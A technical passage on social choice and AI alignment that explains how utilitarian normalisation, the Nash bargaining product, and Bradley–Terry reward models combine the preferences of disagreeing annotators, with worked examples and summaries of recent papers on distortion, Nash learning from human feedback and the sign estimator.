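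In a large population the loss may be small on average. Pivato considers people whose true utility ranges vary randomly, with the same expected value for everybody and a standard deviation no larger than that value. His bound implies that if a group of about 16,000 such people uses relative utilitarianism, it has at least a 95% chance of choosing an option whose mean utility falls short of the best available option's by no more than a tenth of the average range. The bound assumes that the group knows everybody's normalised utilities exactly. It fails if people on one side of the question systematically have wider ranges than people on the other, as in the example of the person in pain.

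### Multiplying gains

The product rule removes people's units without using their best or worst options. It chooses the option with the highest product of people's gains over a fallback point, which is the outcome if the group reaches no agreement.

Suppose option A brings two people gains of 5 and 1, and option B brings them 2 and 3. Maximizing the sum selects A, by 6 to 5, and maximizing the product selects B, by 6 to 5. If the second person's gains are tripled, A brings 5 and 3, and B brings 2 and 9. Maximizing the sum now selects B, by 11 to 8. The products are 15 and 18, each three times as large as before, so maximizing the product still selects B. Multiplying one person's gains by any positive number multiplies every option's product by that number, so the order of the products can't change.

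Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product from four conditions on how two people should settle a bargain:

- Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the situation is the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
- Invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of either person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
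- Independence: if some possible agreements become unavailable, but the chosen one doesn't, it remains the choice.

The two people can also agree to hold a lottery between options, and this is important for the proof.

1. Set both fallback utilities to 0. Find the possible agreement with the highest product of gains, and choose each person's unit so that both gains there equal 1. Invariance allows this.
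2. No possible agreement has gains that total more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
3. Imagine for a moment that every pair of gains with a total of up to 2 were possible. By symmetry and efficiency, the two people would choose (1, 1).
4. Take away the agreements that aren't really possible. Since (1, 1) is still there, independence says they still choose it.

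In the example with options A and B, the product is highest under a lottery that gives B about a 58% chance, whatever units the two people use.

Invariance alone doesn't lead to the product. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) found four conditions, including invariance, that single out a different agreement, in which each person gets the same fraction of the most she could have gained. In the example, this agreement is a lottery that gives B a chance of about 53%.

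### The choice of fallback

Choosing by the sum of utilities requires a common unit but no fallback. Using the product instead removes the need for a common unit, but changing one person's fallback can then change which option is chosen. In the examples below, option A always gives the two people utilities of 5 and 1, and option B always gives them 2 and 3.

| Fallback utilities | Product for A | Product for B | Product chooses |
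|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| 0 and −3 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 6 = 12 | A |
| −100 and −100 | 105 × 101 = 10,605 | 102 × 103 = 10,506 | A |
| −100 and −10 | 105 × 11 = 1,155 | 102 × 13 = 1,326 | B |

In the second row, the second person would be worse off without an agreement, and the option she likes less now has the largest product. Lowering her fallback by just over a third of a unit is enough to cause this change. This is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, since people who need a deal badly tend to get worse terms, but it is much less attractive as a standard of fairness because it can turn an existing disadvantage into a reason for giving someone less.

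*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) uses the product to rank options for a whole society, but measures gains from an "origin", a state that is among the worst possible for everyone. This removes the advantage of a comfortable fallback, but somebody still has to specify how bad the origin is for each person. If it lies a distance Dᵢ below zero, and Dᵢ is large compared with the utilities at stake, the logarithm of person i's gain is approximately ln Dᵢ + Uᵢ/Dᵢ. Maximising the product is then almost the same as maximising the sum of Uᵢ/Dᵢ, so Dᵢ determines each person's weight, as the range does in relative utilitarianism. In the last row of the table, the second person's utilities get about ten times the weight of the first person's because her origin is only a tenth as far below zero.

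The product gives up more of Arrow's conditions than normalisation does. It violates Arrow's independence because its ranking of A and B depends on a third option, the fallback. (Nash's condition of the same name only concerns removing options while the fallback stays fixed.) It also gives up the unrestricted domain because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, it doesn't rank options that leave somebody no better off than the fallback. If the fallback is the status quo, the product can't rank two tax reforms that would each cost one person a pound. In return, once everyone accepts the fallback, proposing a further option can't reverse the choice between A and B.

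### Moral theories as voters

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalisation to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Each moral theory that might set the rewards had a credence, or degree of belief. Without normalisation, if the program maximised the credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards, measuring one theory's rewards in millionths of a unit would give that theory a million times the influence.

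Their "variance voting" rule picks the action a in situation s that maximises

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ is the total future reward that the theory assigns to the action, and μᵢ is its average over the available actions. The variance σᵢ² is an average over all the situations the program meets, so a theory can have more at stake in some than in others.

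They compared this with "Nash voting", which is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the product of gains. Each theory has a learning program that spends a limited budget of votes to maximize that theory's reward.

The tests were simple simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, regardless of how many people were on the track, because each theory's program spent its whole budget on its favourite action. When one budget had to cover two consecutive dilemmas, the programs saved some votes for the second, and the number of people affected the choice. Under variance voting, the number affected the choice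 even in a single dilemma. In a version with three options, variance voting also chose a compromise action that Nash voting did not choose, apart from minor artefacts.

Variance voting did badly when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but it raised the utilitarian theory's variance more than the deontological theory's, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley. With ten people on the track, their utilitarian theory gives −1 for diverting, −10 for doing nothing and −300 for doomsday, while their deontological theory gives −1, 0 and −10. If this were the only decision the agent ever faced, it would divert the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism was above 50% without the doomsday option, but only above about 77% with it.

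Nash voting avoided this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that it satisfies independence but violates Pareto, though they have no proof. They also had trouble getting it to reach a stable equilibrium. Variance voting satisfies Pareto but violates independence.

Deleting any action that every theory ranks below some other action would solve the doomsday problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in general. For example, all three voters prefer B to C, so the group could delete C before normalising, and A would win. But if C were worth 1.01 to the third voter instead of 0.5, she would slightly prefer it to B, so C would have to stay. The normalised totals would then be 2 for A, 2.32 for B and 1 for C, and B would win again.

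## What one reward model does with annotators who disagree

Ecoffet and Lehman could normalise each moral theory's rewards because they had written those rewards themselves. Developers who train chatbots on human judgements have only the annotators' choices. They usually fit one reward function, the pooled reward, to all these choices as if one person had made them. This procedure combines the annotators' preferences even if the developers never decide how to combine them.

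### The fitting step

Each entry in the data records a prompt, two responses, and which response an annotator preferred. If r is the reward model's score for a response, the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1 gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The cross-entropy loss for the entry is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the probability was 10%. Developers train the reward model to minimize the total loss.

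This calculation ignores who the annotators are. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.6, which means a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. One person who picked A 60% of the time would produce the same difference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

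When developers train the language model on this reward, they also try to keep its behaviour close to the original. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two responses over the other by exp(kd), where d is the difference in their rewards and k sets how strongly training favours higher reward. With k = 20, a difference of 0.1 multiplies those odds by about seven. So it matters which response scores higher, even when the scores are close.

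### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

With two responses, the one that annotators choose more often gets the higher reward. With more than two, the reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average rate at which annotators prefer a response to the alternatives. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators' choices between y and z that favour y, and let q(y) be the probability of sampling y.

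1. The average loss is −Σ q(y) q(z) P(y, z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)), added up over all pairs.
2. A small increase in r(y) changes this loss at the rate q(y) Σ q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)], where the sum now runs over z.
3. At the minimum this rate is zero, so Σ q(z) P(y, z) = Σ q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)). The left-hand side is the Borda count of y.
4. The right-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ q(z) σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response, and it is increasing. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

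Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the choices came from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof doesn't need that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to reward models trained on people who disagree.

The five voters from the earlier Borda example can serve as annotators. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that annotators will choose A over B 42% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A. No three rewards can match all three choice rates. If A had a higher reward than B, the model would predict that annotators choose A over C more often than B over C, but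 they prefer A to C by only 60% to 40% and B to C unanimously.

The proof requires enough comparisons to reveal the true choice rates, pairs whose two responses come independently from the same source, and a loss that has a minimum at finite rewards. The last condition fails if, for example, everyone prefers A to everything else, because raising A's reward then always reduces the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty on large rewards, and they assume that all pairs are equally likely to come up.

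Because the Borda count averages over the sampled responses, changing the mix of responses can change which one gets the higher reward. In the example, B gets a higher reward than A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. A chatbot that produces many rewordings of C could push C over that threshold without any annotator changing her mind. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way.

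Another condition is that each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way round, which can't happen when the scores are independent.

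Many developers also replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The reward then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both of the others and comes first, whereas B comes first if the developers keep all the labels from the same five people.

### Annotators who always choose what they prefer

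Suppose first that each annotator always chooses the option they rank higher. The labels then depend only on the annotators' rankings, so increasing rescalings of their utilities do not change the fitted rewards, even if the rescaling differs between annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite the Borda count as the average, over annotators, of a response's percentile among all the responses, measured by each annotator's own utilities. A percentile depends only on order. Like the normalisation methods, this removes the unit of each person's utilities, but it also removes the sizes of the gaps between them.

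The pooled reward can also disagree with both majority rule and total utility. Suppose three annotators each assign utilities of 10, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, and the other two each assign 0, 2 and 1. A wins every majority vote and has a total utility of 30, against 7 for B and 2 for C, but the pooled reward ranks B first.

In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 is worth a to everyone. An option a of 0.8 or more is worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its mean utility is also a. The option with the highest mean utility is therefore 1, but its Borda count is only about 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for an option just below 0.8. The standard method learned rewards that closely followed the Borda count.

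They also describe a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. The case resembles Mr Smith's evening of bridge, except that nobody voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, however, that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

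### Annotators who waver

If annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise and a noise scale of 1, the pooled rate of choosing A over B is the average of σ(dᵢ), where dᵢ is annotator i's utility for A minus their utility for B. Rescaling one annotator's utilities can therefore change the reward. For the three voters with differences of +1, +1 and −1.5, the average is 0.548, so A gets the higher reward. Doubling the third voter's difference to −3 gives B the higher total utility, but the average falls only to 0.503, so A still gets the higher reward. B gets the higher reward only when the third voter's difference is below about −3.23.

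*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a larger example, in which an option competes with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The option is worth +1 to 70% of annotators and, in the version used here, −3 to the other 30%. Its mean utility is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so a utilitarian would reject it. But the majority chooses it 73% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, so its pooled choice rate is 0.526. Because this is above one half, the option gets a positive reward.

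| Change | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Mean utility | Pooled choice rate | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −3 | −0.2 | 0.526 | +0.10 |
| Minority's × 1,000 | +1 | −3,000 | −899.3 | 0.512 | +0.05 |
| Majority's halved | +0.5 | −3 | −0.55 | 0.450 | −0.20 |
| Everybody's halved | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.490 | −0.04 |
| Everybody's doubled | +2 | −6 | −0.4 | 0.617 | +0.48 |

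The minority can't reverse the result by caring more. Its members already reject the option 95% of the time, and even if they always rejected it, the pooled rate would still be 0.7 × 0.731 = 0.512. If the majority were smaller than about 68%, its choices alone would not keep the rate above one half, and a minority with strong enough preferences could win. Halving the majority's utility from +1 to +0.5 does reverse the result, because its members then choose the option only 62% of the time.

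The last two rows are stranger, because in most of the theories in the earlier sections, halving or doubling everybody's utilities is a harmless change of unit. Here it affects the reward, because the noise scale stays at 1. If all the annotators were tired and chose twice as noisily, which has the same effect as halving everybody's utilities, the reward would turn negative and agree with the mean, although their preferences hadn't changed. A relabelling like the clerk's would not change the reward, because it also rescales the noise.

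Pooled data can't show whether each annotator chooses consistently. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula for annotators who always do. Each response has one true score, each annotator adds her own fixed bias for or against it, and she always picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the share who prefer one response is the logistic function of the difference in true scores. A 73% choice rate for response A could therefore come from 73 people in 100 who always choose A, or from 100 people who each choose it 73% of the time. Doubling everyone's utilities would change the labels only in the second case.

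### Why decisive annotators count for less

Aouad and colleagues also give a formula for each annotator's weight in the pooled reward, assuming that utilities are linear. Each response has a list of features, such as accuracy and length, and an annotator's utility is a sum of them weighted by her own vector β. If X is the first response's features minus the second's, she picks the first with probability σ(X·β). The reward model has the same form, with a single vector b for all annotators.

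1. At the smallest loss, the average of σ(X·b)X over pairs equals the average of σ(X·β)X over pairs and annotators.
2. Suppose X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. A result called Stein's lemma says that the average of g(X)X is then Σ times the average gradient of g. The gradient of σ(X·β) is σ′(X·β)β, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function.
3. Applying this to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves E[σ′(X·b)] b on the left and the average of w(β)β over annotators on the right, where w(β) = E[σ′(X·β)].
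4. The factor in front of b is just a positive number, so b points in the same direction as the average of w(β)β.

The weight w(β) is the average slope of the annotator's choice curve over the pairs in the data. The slope at each pair is σ(1 − σ), which is also the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 for an undecided annotator, 0.09 for someone who picks one response 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. An annotator who already picks one response almost every time can hardly pick it more often, so a stronger preference barely changes her labels.

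The table shows the weights when the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. An annotator's strength is the length of β, and her influence is her weight multiplied by her strength.

| Strength | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |

Raising an annotator's strength from 0.1 to 1 multiplies their influence by about eight, but raising it from 1 to 10 less than doubles it. Aouad and colleagues claim that influence falls to zero as strength grows without limit, so that the most decisive annotators are ignored. This seems wrong for normally distributed data. At a large strength t, the slope is noticeably above zero only for a fraction of pairs proportional to 1/t, and the weight is about 0.399/t. Multiplying by t gives an influence that levels off at 0.399. The most decisive annotators therefore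 still have a vote, as the minority does in the 70/30 example, but no influence beyond that.

Weighting annotators unequally can make the pooled reward depend on a feature that they are neutral about on average. Another example from Aouad and colleagues has two features, say accuracy and brevity. Half the annotators put a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on brevity, and the other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. On average they value accuracy and are neutral about brevity. But because the first group has stronger preferences, it gets a smaller weight than the second, about 0.141 against 0.207. The pooled reward therefore puts a positive weight on brevity, about 23% as large as its weight on accuracy.

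### Between the mean and the vote

The pooled reward follows mean utility closely when utility differences are small compared with the noise. The logistic function is then almost a straight line, σ(d) ≈ 1/2 + d/4, so averaging over annotators gives a choice rate of about 1/2 plus a quarter of the mean difference, and the fitted reward difference is almost exactly the mean utility difference. When utility differences are large, the logistic function is almost a step from 0 to 1, so the choice rate is close to the share of annotators who prefer the option.

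Dividing all the utilities in the 70/30 example by ten gives +0.1 and −0.3. The mean is then −0.02 and the pooled reward is −0.019. Multiplying the original utilities by ten gives +10 and −30, and the choice rate is 0.70, the majority's share of the vote. The pooled reward changes sign when all the original utilities are multiplied by about 0.69.

The weight formula has the same two limits. When all the annotators have weak preferences, each weight is close to 0.25 and the pooled reward points in the direction of the mean. When they all have very strong preferences, each annotator's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of her utility differences, so the pooled reward adds up utilities with the same spread. This is the variance normalisation that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defended, although nobody chose it here.

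In elections with noisy voters, the weights come from the same kind of curve, but at a utility difference of zero, because both candidates end up proposing the same policy. With logistic noise of the same size for everyone, all the weights are 0.25, and a voter whose utilities triple gets three times the influence. Annotators instead compare responses the developers have sampled, and the utility differences between these don't shrink to zero. If one candidate had to propose the option in the 70/30 example and the other its alternative, the option would get 52.6% of the expected vote, as it does in the pooled data.

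Developers could imitate the election by asking annotators to compare responses that are nearly alike. But this would mean paying for many comparisons, because each choice would be close to a coin toss. With utilities of +0.1 and −0.3, the choice rate is 0.495, and it would take about 41,000 comparisons of that one pair before a 95% confidence interval typically excluded one half.

The worst case can get worse when annotators choose more carefully, because less noisy choices carry less information about how strongly they prefer a response. Halpern and colleagues report a bound for annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who share a noise scale s. If there are at least three responses and s is small, the best response can have at least about 1/s times the mean utility of the response with the highest pooled reward, which is a factor of roughly 20 at s = 0.05. For any other rule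 that uses only one comparison from each annotator, the worst-case factor is at least about 1/(2s).

The pooled reward still ranks responses by mean utility in some populations where annotators differ widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for annotators who always choose the response they prefer, if their departures from the mean are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The proof also requires some departures to be close together, as they are under normal and uniform distributions. The mean and the median utility difference then have the same sign for every pair of responses, as in Pivato's reasonable profiles. The same-distribution condition fails when opinions divide more sharply over some responses than others, as they probably do when one response refuses a request and the other complies.

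Without such a condition, a different loss function couldn't recover the mean from the same choice rates. A population in which everyone values the option at +0.10 chooses it 52.6% of the time. So does the population in which 70% value it at +1 and 30% at −3, although its mean is negative. Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, assumes that annotators' departures from the mean are symmetric, which rules out the 70/30 population.

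### Disagreement in real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested conflicting labels on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on these labels and used them to score pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. The model trained on both also predicted helpfulness labels less accurately than the helpfulness model (68% versus 73%). The experiment shows that conflicting instructions affect the reward, but it doesn't separate the effect of the Borda count from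 the other difficulties of learning from mixed data.

Annotators often disagree even when they all have the same instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined two datasets that kept every annotator's label. The first has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and the second has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of them in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while factual errors and other defects played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in taste rather than carelessness.

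They then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators were split as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label and not just the majority's. A model that had learned the choice rates would have given the responses similar scores when annotators were split and very different scores when they agreed.

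Zhang and colleagues measured this by the probability that a contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a pair on which annotators agree. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two much larger reward models released by other developers scored 0.49 and 0.40. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do, but they show that practice can be far from the conditions of the Borda theorem. A reward model trained on only a few labels per pair has to estimate the choice rate from the text, and these models estimated it poorly.

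Aouad and colleagues later used simulated annotators to estimate how much pooling distorts the mean. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini survey answers from 200 real people and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another. They used these probabilities to work out a utility vector for each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the correct answer. A pooled reward fitted to sampled choices disagreed with this average on about 12% of pairs. When they multiplied the variance between people by 12, it disagreed on 18%. Some of this error probably comes from limited data rather than pooling.

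The "correct" average also depends on an assumption about noise. Aouad and colleagues set everyone's noise scale to 1 when they turned choice probabilities into utilities. If some of the 200 people are more consistent than others, their utilities look larger than they are, and the average used as the standard gives them too much weight.

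## Proposals for combining annotators, and which rescalings they survive

Several proposals would replace the pooled reward with a deliberately chosen rule. They differ in what annotators must provide and in how doubling one annotator's utilities affects the result.

### Training a chatbot to win votes

A reward model gives each response one score, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Suppose annotators choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Matching these rates would require each of the three score differences to be ln 2, or about 0.69. But Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that score differences always add up to zero around a cycle, and these add up to 2.08.

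A maximal lottery is a voting rule that copes with cycles by giving each response a probability instead of a score. Let M(x, y) be the share of choices between x and y that favour x, minus the share that favour y. A lottery π is maximal if

Σ π(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y

No response would beat a random draw from the maximal lottery more than half the time. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability. In the five-annotator example, where three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the lottery always picks A, although the pooled reward puts B first. In the ten-person cycle, where B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3 and A beats C by 6 to 4, the lottery gives A and C 40% each and B 20%.

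Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this rule to chatbots. Developers estimate how often annotators prefer one response to another, then train the chatbot on a game in which it and a rival answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer annotators would choose more often wins. The goal is a chatbot that no rival can beat more than half the time, as long as both stay close to the original model. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the result approximates a maximal lottery. They recommend it partly because near-duplicate responses then share their probability instead of changing the winner.

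The method rests on the ordinalist view. If every annotator always chooses the response she prefers, M depends only on rankings, and no increasing rescaling of anyone's utilities can change the lottery. But noisy annotators choose at rates that depend on the size of their utilities, so M depends on size too. In the 70/30 example, where an option is worth +1 to 70% of annotators and −3 to the rest, annotators choose the option 52.6% of the time, so the lottery always picks it. Halving the majority's utilities lowers the rate to 45%, and the lottery then never picks it. With only two responses, Nash learning and the pooled reward both depend only on this rate, so they favour the same response.

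### How much utility a vote can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far such methods can fall short of a utilitarian's choice. They define a method's distortion as the highest mean utility any permitted chatbot could achieve, divided by the mean utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method might achieve only a fifth of the highest mean utility.

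They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β is the Bradley–Terry temperature, the reciprocal of the noise scale, so despite the name, a higher β means more consistent choices.

For Nash learning, the distortion is exactly

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5.0 when β is 10. The proof that it can't be worse takes four steps.

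1. As the utility difference grows from 0 to 1, the choice probability rises from one half to σ(β), steeply at first and then more slowly. The curve's slope is β/4 at the start, and its average slope is b = σ(β) − 1/2.
2. The curve therefore lies between two straight lines, which gives P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u(x) − b·u(y) for every annotator, whichever response she prefers.
3. Let the trained chatbot play against the chatbot with the highest mean utility. It wins at least half the time, because no rival can beat it. Averaging step 2 over annotators and responses gives 0 ≤ (β/4)U − b·U*, where U is the trained chatbot's mean utility and U* is the best chatbot's.
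4. So U*/U is at most β/(4b), which equals the formula above.

No other method can guarantee less distortion if each annotator supplies one comparison. Suppose β is 10 and there are many responses. About 31.6% of annotators value A at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Then annotators choose A over any alternative 50% of the time, and every other pair also splits evenly. A's mean utility is 0.316, which is 4.6 times the 0.068 of each alternative. Because the data don't distinguish A from the rest, any method has to pick arbitrarily and will usually pick one of the alternatives. The ratio approaches 5.0 as the majority's utility of 0.1 falls towards zero and the minority gets smaller to keep the votes even.

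When β is large and there is no limit on how far training can move the chatbot, the pooled reward's distortion is at least roughly β and at most about β²/4. If there is a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. In one version, β is 10 and nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If almost all the sampled responses are c, then a and b are almost always compared with c, and b wins slightly more often than a because of its few supporters. The pooled reward therefore ranks b above a. If the original chatbot hardly ever produces c, and training can't change that, the chatbot ends up producing b, whose mean utility is about 500 times lower than a's. Nash learning compares a with b directly, and a wins 73% of the time.

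This case requires training comparisons between responses that are very different from those the chatbot produces. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly the pooled reward can perform when the compared responses match the chatbot's.

All these bounds assume that β is the same for everyone, so they use noise as the common unit of utility. Suppose half the annotators value A at 1 and B at 0, with a noise scale of 10. The other half value A at 0 and B at 0.1, with a noise scale of 0.1. Annotators then choose A over B 40% of the time, so Nash learning picks B, even though A's mean utility is 0.5, 10 times B's 0.05. The bound on this ratio would be 5.0 if everyone had the smaller noise scale and almost 1 if everyone had the larger one.

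### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different users different answers. Suppose half of its users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any fixed lottery over the two responses has a mean utility of 0.5, but a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can achieve a mean of 1 by giving each group the response it prefers.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to this case. The developers list groups of users in advance, and a user can belong to several. If the groups didn't overlap, the developers could solve a separate problem for each. With K overlapping groups, there may be 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, with few annotators in each. The algorithm instead keeps one lottery for every group. In each round it draws a user, combines the lotteries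 of her groups into one, and updates those groups' lotteries after a single comparison.

It guarantees each group the same distortion factor that Nash learning guarantees the whole population, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. The number of users it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but roughly doubles when the smallest group is half as large. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, and training can move the chatbot far enough to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

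Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings as the true utilities. On average, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. But averaging the ratings treats a point on one person's scale as equal in value to a point on another's.

If the groups don't overlap, rescaling the utilities of people in one group can't change what another group gets. In the 70/30 example, a chatbot that could tell the two camps apart would give the option to the majority and the alternative to the minority, however anyone's utilities were scaled. If members of a group disagree, that group's result again depends on noisy choice rates. Separate answers also don't help with decisions that affect everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain to anybody how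 to make a weapon.

### Counting errors instead of measuring them

Other proposals keep a single reward model and change the loss. This might be necessary when rewards are a weighted sum of a response's features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for such rewards, a large family of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry one, fails two conditions, Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires the fitted reward to rank every pair as the majority does if some available reward function does so. In their counterexample, two responses have almost identical features and everyone prefers the same one, but the fitted reward ranks them the wrong way round.

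Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss that satisfies both conditions. With the five annotators who rank A, B and C, for example, giving less weight to comparisons with C restores the majority's order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also uses weights, giving less to responses that resemble many others. Both methods reweight responses or comparisons, which doesn't put annotators on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't affect a majority-consistent method when the labels show people's true rankings and some available reward function can match every majority. When the labels are noisy, the method follows the majority of labels, which rescaling can change.

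The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues aims for mean utility instead. It replaces cross-entropy with a loss that counts only how many labels the reward model gets the wrong way round:

loss = −average of (2Y − 1) × sign(r(x₁) − r(x₂))

Here Y is 1 if the annotator chose x₁ and 0 if she chose x₂. The reward that minimises this loss ranks pairs by mean utility if annotators' departures from the mean are symmetric.

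1. Write an annotator's utility difference between two responses as t + e, where t is the population's mean difference and e is her departure from it.
2. Suppose a departure of any size is as likely to be positive as negative. If t is zero, the overall choice rate is exactly one half, because σ(e) and σ(−e) add up to 1.
3. Raising t makes every annotator more likely to choose the first response, so the choice rate is above one half exactly when t is positive.
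4. The loss is smallest when the reward ranks every pair as most labels do, and by step 3 this is the order of mean utility.

The proof requires the differences in utility between responses to be symmetric. As worded, the general assumption in Aouad and colleagues' paper is only that people's utilities for each response are symmetric, which isn't enough. Suppose three annotators value A at 1, 0 and −1, and B at 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1. Each list is symmetric about its mean, and B's mean is higher by 0.1. But the differences, A minus B, are +0.9, +0.9 and −2.1, so annotators choose A 51% of the time. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Aouad and colleagues assume that the vectors of weights are symmetric, which rules out such cases.

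Two equally large camps always meet the condition if the members of each camp agree. Suppose half the annotators value an option at +3 and half at −1, compared with an alternative at 0. The mean is +1 and the choice rate is 61%. Multiplying the second camp's utilities by four lowers the mean to −0.5 and the choice rate to 49%, so both the sum and the estimator switch to the alternative. The estimator switches only because annotators' choices are noisy. If annotators always chose whichever they valued more, the rate would stay at 50% however strongly either camp felt.

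In the 70/30 example, the departures from the mean are asymmetric, at +1.2 for most people and −2.8 for the rest. Most labels favour the option, so the sign estimator accepts it, as the pooled reward does, even though its mean is negative.

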